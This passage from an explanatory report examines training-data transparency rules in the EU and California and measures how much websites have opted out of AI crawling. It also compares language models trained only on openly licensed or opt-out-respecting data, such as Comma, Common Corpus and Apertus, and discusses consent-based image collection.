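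The EU's AI Office published a template in July 2025 that requires more specific information than California's law. Developers have to name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they scraped the most content. But Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting approximate ranges instead of precise figures. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

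Compliance with the EU's transparency rules on training data has been patchy. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that Hugging Face, which also builds models, had published detailed summaries before enforcement began, while leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions. Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz assessed the published summaries for a 2026 conference paper. The project's website, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, describes the summaries as hard to find, vague and incomplete, and lists 46 models that seem to have none. That number is preliminary, and the researchers ask readers to send any summaries they missed.

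Still, a specific template seems to produce more information than a general request. Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 names particular sources, such as Common Crawl, while PYMNTS found broad categories in the early California filings. Dataset sites with different forms show a similar difference. Neither comparison is an experiment, and the prospect of a fine may have mattered as much as the template's questions.

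### Secrets, lawsuits and missing reasons

Developers object that some of the information does not exist. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that many models use scraped or third-party data of unclear origin, and that it may not be feasible for a developer to check the licences or look for personal information. This is a real difficulty with old data, but it is also a good reason to keep records from the start, as Gebru and colleagues recommended, because records are hard to reconstruct later.

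The trade-secret argument is stronger for some data than for others. If xAI paid for an unusual dataset that improved Grok, a competitor could learn from its name alone what to buy. Disclosing the use of Common Crawl reveals little, since so many developers use it. IBM's high score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything in the index and stay in business, but IBM doesn't compete for the most capable model, so disclosure may hurt it less.

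Disclosure can also help people sue. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, writes that copyright suits have given developers a reason to reveal as little as possible. A company that names a collection of pirated books gives their authors evidence, which it can avoid doing by writing "publicly available data" instead. Developers could avoid both problems by showing the details to a regulator in confidence. The AI Act already requires this in part, since developers must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. This doesn't help a writer who wants to check whether her own books were used.

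Orr mainly objects that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would not make developers accountable. Readers might learn what a company put in a dataset but not why, or how they could challenge the decision. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Other research shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards makes an improvised process look orderly, which hides the points where someone could have decided differently. He compares the current disclosures to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

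Orr is right that reasons matter, and writing a collection policy in advance, as archivists do, is one way to record them before anyone can revise them to look better. But a list of contents is enough to address some harms. LAION could remove the abuse images that Thiel had traced through its links without knowing why its filters had missed them. Dodge and colleagues learned what C4's word list had removed by running Google's published code, which was more informative than any explanation Google might have written.

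### Which mechanism has worked, and how to test the others

Outside scrutiny has the best record of changing practice. The audits of ImageNet, 80 Million Tiny Images and LAION led to real changes, and the Transparency Index got companies to disclose more in 2024. However, most of the successful auditors had access to the data or the code. There is much less evidence that a short public summary can lead to similar changes, although a regulator or a court could use one to decide where to look.

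The evidence that documentation and disclosure help people make informed choices about datasets is mixed. Engineers in Boyd's study noticed more problems when they had a datasheet, but most developers ignored the cleaned version of ImageNet. The claim that documenting a dataset prompts reflection rests mostly on the hopes of the people who designed the forms, and the interviews are evidence against it.

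A site such as Hugging Face could run a randomised trial to test whether prompting people to reflect changes how they make datasets. Half the people starting a new dataset would see the usual template, and the rest would also have to answer questions about consent and harmful uses. Reviewers who did not know which form each person had seen would then compare the first upload with the released version and count how many people had removed names, asked for permission or made other changes. Counting completed forms would not be enough, because people can fill in a form without changing anything.

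Such a trial would be practical. In March 2023, Hugging Face was gaining about 950 datasets a week. If 16% were about people, as in Rondina and colleagues' small sample from the site, that would be about 150 a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of makers who changed their data, the trial would need about 430 datasets in each group, or roughly six weeks of uploads. The trial would miss decisions people made before they reached the site, so a research funder would have to run a similar one with applicants who had not yet collected their data.

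Judge Bernal left open whether public summaries are useful, and that question would be easier to study. Researchers could describe a task, ask people to choose between two models for it, and give half of them the companies' actual summaries. If the people who received summaries did not choose the better model more often than those who didn't, California would have to defend its law on some ground other than consumer choice.

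## Whether models trained on permitted data can perform well

In January 2024, OpenAI told a committee of the British House of Lords that it would be impossible to train the leading AI models without copyrighted material. Several research groups have since trained language models on permitted data and measured their performance. The results depend heavily on what counts as permission.

### Five grades of permission

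| Grade | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | Nobody holds copyright, because it expired, never applied or the owner gave it up | People described in old books or court records never agreed to anything |
| Open licence | The copyright holder lets anyone use, change and share the work | The holder may never have thought about AI training |
| Respected opt-out | The developer leaves out sites that object | Silence counts as permission, and writers rarely control the sites that host their work |
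| Paid licence | The rights holder agrees and receives money | The rights holder may be a publisher or a platform instead of the author |
| Individual consent | Each person agrees to a stated use | Asking is expensive, and people who need the money may not feel free to refuse |

Releasing work under an open licence is not the same as consenting to AI training. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) count a licence as open only if it allows use for any purpose, which excludes licences that forbid commercial use. They concede that someone who chose such a licence may not have considered AI training, though most open licences cover media "now known or hereafter devised". Many open licences also require users to credit the author. A dataset can do so by listing its sources, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the training texts that influenced it.

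Licence labels are often wrong. People repost copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. An open licence on a collection also may not cover its contents. FineWeb's licence, for example, covers the compilation, while the people who wrote the web pages keep their copyright.

Even careful projects rely on models trained on data used without permission. Kandpal and colleagues left out text written by language models because its legal status is unclear when the model learned from unlicensed data. But they used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe 470,000 hours of openly licensed YouTube videos. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) used a version of Meta's Llama 3 to correct scanning errors in old books.

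### How much of the web has opted out

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective, measured how quickly websites were restricting AI developers' access. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 sites included in the large text datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, using monthly copies of their robots.txt files and terms of service going back to 2016. It counted a site as restricted if its robots.txt file completely blocked at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and the Internet Archive.

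The share of tokens in the three datasets that came from restricted sites rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from less than 3% to between 20% and 33%, and news sites accounted for much of the increase. Terms of service restricted crawling more widely, covering sites that supplied about 45% of C4's tokens, but most crawlers cannot read such terms.

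These figures overstate what any one developer would lose by obeying robots.txt. In a sample of C4's largest sites, OpenAI was blocked from 25.9% of the tokens, Anthropic from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. A site's owner has to list each crawler by name, so less famous companies are often not blocked. Some owners also get the names wrong. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise but failed to block its crawler, ClaudeBot.

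They predicted that another 2% to 4% of tokens would become restricted by April 2025. A Swiss team's January 2025 measurement roughly fits this forecast. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found that excluding sites that blocked AI crawlers removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. The dataset and the list of crawlers differed, so the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing.

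Longpre and colleagues recommended letting website owners specify how others may use their pages instead of who may visit them, and newer standards try to do this. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced signals that let a site accept search engines while refusing AI training. The same month, Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed Really Simple Licensing, which lets a site state its terms and prices in a form that crawlers can read. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is drafting a common vocabulary for stating how content may be used. A crawler can ignore all of these signals unless the site also blocks it.

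American courts have begun to decide when developers need permission to use copyrighted work. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. That June, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales, but he said authors with better evidence would often win. Under these rulings, developers can sometimes lawfully train on books without permission.

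### What respecting opt-outs costs

Fan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their data. Both had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, but one used FineWeb-Edu and the other used the version without opted-out sites. They call the difference in performance the "data compliance gap".

On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8% and the other 42.5%. This advantage comes entirely from WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50% and the two models scored 57.5% and 52.2%. Without WinoGrande, the model that respected opt-outs is behind by 0.3 points. Both models did no better than guessing on CommonsenseQA, so that test could not have revealed a difference. The study is good evidence that respecting opt-outs lowers small models' performance very little, but weaker evidence that it doesn't lower it at all.

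The team then also removed 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole industry opting out. The average score and scores on questions about politics and recent facts hardly changed. One reason is that other sites republish the news. When the researchers removed opted-out sites, the share of documents containing a 50-token passage that also appears on the *New York Times* site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Opting out therefore does not keep a publisher's articles out of the model, and honoring opt-outs has little effect on performance partly because copies remain on other sites.

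Medicine was the main exception. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that had opted out. Including those pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. These gains are small, and the PubMedQA score did not improve when the researchers repeated this with a model trained on less text. But larger models absorb more from their training data, so leaving out the medical sites might hurt their performance more.

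### Models built from openly licensed text

Requiring an open licence is much stricter than honouring opt-outs. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that met this requirement, including research papers, government documents, patents, old books and computer code. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens.

To compare the filtered text with other datasets, the researchers trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from one dataset. The table gives averages of the seven test scores they list (their own averages are one or two points higher). In HellaSwag, one of the seven tests, the model chooses the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene.

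| Training data | Source | Average of seven tests | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Scraped web | 42.4% | 48.2% |
| OSCAR | Scraped web, lightly filtered | 39.4% | 40.8% |
| Common Pile (filtered) | Public domain and open licences | 39.2% | 39.9% |
| The Pile | Mixed, partly unlicensed | 38.0% | 35.8% |
| Common Corpus | Public domain and open licences | 35.7% | 33.6% |
| KL3M | Mostly government documents | 34.2% | 29.9% |

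The Common Pile was the best of the openly licensed datasets, but it was three points behind FineWeb. It matched or slightly beat FineWeb on school science questions and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, but did much worse on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the dataset has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports. Scientists and governments often publish under open licences, but people writing about their everyday lives seldom do.

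They also trained two larger models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. They trained the first on a trillion tokens, repeating the best sources six times to make up for the shortage of text. They trained the second on the same mixture twice, so some sources were used as many as 16 times. They compared both with models of about the same size trained on unlicensed text.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of all 11 tests | Average without the two coding tests |
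|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4% | 59.9% |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3% | 59.7% |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3% | 69.1% |

Comma's lead over the Llama models comes from coding, where open licences are common. Without the coding tests, it was about one point behind both rivals at a trillion tokens and 1.5 points behind at two trillion. The rivals also date from 2023 and early 2024, so Comma benefited from newer methods of filtering and training. Kandpal and colleagues showed that openly licensed text can produce a useful model, which many people doubted. Their smaller experiment is better evidence of how much the licence rule lowers performance, because every model in it was trained the same way.

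Common Corpus, compiled by Langlais and colleagues, is larger and multilingual, with almost exactly two trillion tokens. Most are in the public domain, including old newspapers and books from national libraries. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, close to the 79.9% scored by Google's Gemma 3 1B. It did much worse on tests of choosing which of two endings fits a story (52.6% against 59.4%) and which of two causes or effects is more plausible (54.1% against 59.3%). Guessing would score 50% on both, so the model had learned grammar well but little of the reasoning these tests require. Old newspapers may be more useful for learning a language than for learning common sense, although the two models also differed in other ways.

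Common Corpus did poorly in Kandpal and colleagues' comparison partly because all the tests were in English. The teams behind Common Corpus and the Common Pile also disagree about what counts as permitted data. Common Corpus includes a large set of YouTube transcripts and papers found through OpenAlex, a research catalogue. The Common Pile excludes both because its makers did not trust the licence information.

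Langlais and colleagues say their dataset, Common Corpus, is large enough only for small models. The supply of permitted text is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But Qwen3's developers trained it on 18 times as many tokens as Common Corpus contains, and training on the same text again helps less after several passes.

### Apertus

Apertus, a pair of models from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is the largest test so far of training while respecting opt-outs. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) trained the two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages.

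The Apertus team applied opt-outs retroactively. Most datasets that respect robots.txt follow the file as it stood when the crawler visited, so a site that began blocking crawlers in 2024 may still appear in a copy from 2015. The team checked the robots.txt files of up to two million of the largest sites in January 2025 and deleted everything from those that blocked AI crawlers, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. If a site's file was unavailable, the team treated its text as usable. The team also left some tokens out of the loss calculation during training, which made it harder for the models to memorise passages word for word.

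Before post-training, the smaller Apertus model scored 61.6% on MMLU, close to the 63.4% of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The larger one scored 65.2%, far below the 75.9% of Llama 3.1 70B. Both Apertus models used the same kind of data, so the opt-outs alone probably don't explain the larger model's shortfall, unless large models benefit much more from the missing pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate, the size of each adjustment to its weights, too low, but they had no time to test other values.

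Apertus did better in languages other than English, which made up about 40% of its training text. On XCOPA, the multilingual test of causes and effects, the larger model had the highest score of all the models tested. It also beat every other fully open model on exam questions from around the world in 44 languages, though Llama 3.1 70B scored higher.

After post-training, the larger Apertus model solved 77.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of Apertus's competitors had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, but the Apertus team had not yet used it. This is a difference in training method more than in data. The team filtered its post-training data by licence, but its permission rules did not cover help from other models. It relied on Alibaba's Qwen3 to judge some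 of the model's answers and on a scoring model built from Llama.

### A comparison that would isolate the data

All these models are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Data may be part of the reason, but the leading developers also use far more computing power and much more elaborate post-training, and they do not publish enough detail to separate these causes. Even the gap between Comma and Qwen3 8B, which are about the same size, could come from Qwen3's much longer training.

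To isolate the data, researchers would train the same model four times, changing only the dataset:

1. The ordinary scraped web.
2. The same web without sites that have opted out.
3. Public domain and openly licensed text only.
4. A random sample of the scraped web with as many distinct tokens as the openly licensed text.

The fourth run would separate the effect of having less text from the effect of having a different kind of text. If the fourth run did as well as the first but the third did worse, the problem would be a lack of some subjects, such as everyday life, rather than a lack of text. All four runs would need the same languages, computing power and post-training. The researchers would also have to choose their tests in advance and repeat each run, since chance alone can move a score by several points. The tests should include medicine and dialects as well as coding.

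A university group with access to a supercomputer could run this experiment. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so four runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each would take about 3% of the computation used to train the larger Apertus model. Repeating the experiment at several smaller sizes would show whether the gap grows with model size, although predictions for the largest models would still be uncertain.

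### Consent for pictures of people

Individual consent is the most demanding grade of permission, and Sony AI has tried to obtain it for pictures of people. Its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) describes it as the first public, consent-based collection of images of people from around the world for measuring bias in a wide range of image tasks. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) says the dataset took three years to make.

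Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that participants received detailed information about the project and its risks before they agreed. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that Sony paid them and that they can have their pictures removed at any time. Most people in scraped datasets have no such control.

FHIBE contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions. According to a second-hand summary by AllMind AI, the initial cost of collecting them was more than $750,000, or about $73 a picture. That is much less than the $460 a picture that the US government paid for its face database in the 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation. But at $73 a picture, a dataset the size of LAION-400M would cost about $29 billion.

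FHIBE is meant for testing models, which takes far fewer pictures than training them. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) explains that the dataset also records conditions such as the camera and lighting, so researchers can look for the cause of an error as well as the group it affects. For example, Engadget reports that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, partly because their hairstyles varied more. Some models also gave stereotyped answers to neutral questions about a person's job, describing people from certain groups as thieves or drug dealers.

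These results show that a dataset collected with consent can be used to find faults in models trained on data collected without it. They leave open whether enough data could be collected with consent to train a general image model. Te Hiku Media's volunteers provided enough data for a narrower task, Māori speech recognition.

### Who gains from permission rules

Advocates of asking permission can point out that respecting opt-outs has reduced performance very little in every careful test so far. Fan and colleagues recommend that all developers respect them. OpenAI's claim of impossibility also looks too strong for useful small models, since Comma roughly matched the Llama models of 2023.

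Defenders of scraping can reply that matching a 2023 model is a low standard, and that respecting opt-outs does little harm to performance only because most sites have not opted out. If most did, developers would be left with something more like the Common Pile, which covers everyday life poorly. Openly licensed writing may be especially hard to find from speakers of minority dialects, whom large collections were supposed to represent.

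If removing every news site makes no measurable difference to a model's performance, a developer also has little reason to pay any one publisher much for training data. Publishers might do better selling access to new articles that a model can look up when it answers a question, since old copies cannot replace them.

Permission rules may also favour rich companies. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data even a low wage would cost billions of dollars, which a few companies could afford but a university could not. Large platforms also have their users' data, and any company that scraped the web before 2023 may still have copies of pages that newcomers can no longer collect.

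Opt-outs can hurt small users more directly. Many sites block Common Crawl because AI companies use its archive, but Longpre and colleagues note that more than 10,000 research articles have cited it. In their sample, C4's largest sites blocked Common Crawl from 13.3% of their tokens and Google's search crawler from 1.0%. A site that needs visitors from Google can hardly block its crawler, but Common Crawl, as a non-profit archive, has no such advantage.

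However, having no permission rules also favours rich companies, because they can survive a lawsuit. Few start-ups could have paid Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Anyone can download the Common Pile or Common Corpus for free, with much less risk of being sued. The effect on competition therefore depends on the kind of permission. Requiring every developer to buy licences would protect the largest firms. Opt-outs would reduce those firms' head start if regulators applied them to old copies as well as new crawls, and public money for openly licensed text would help everyone else catch up.
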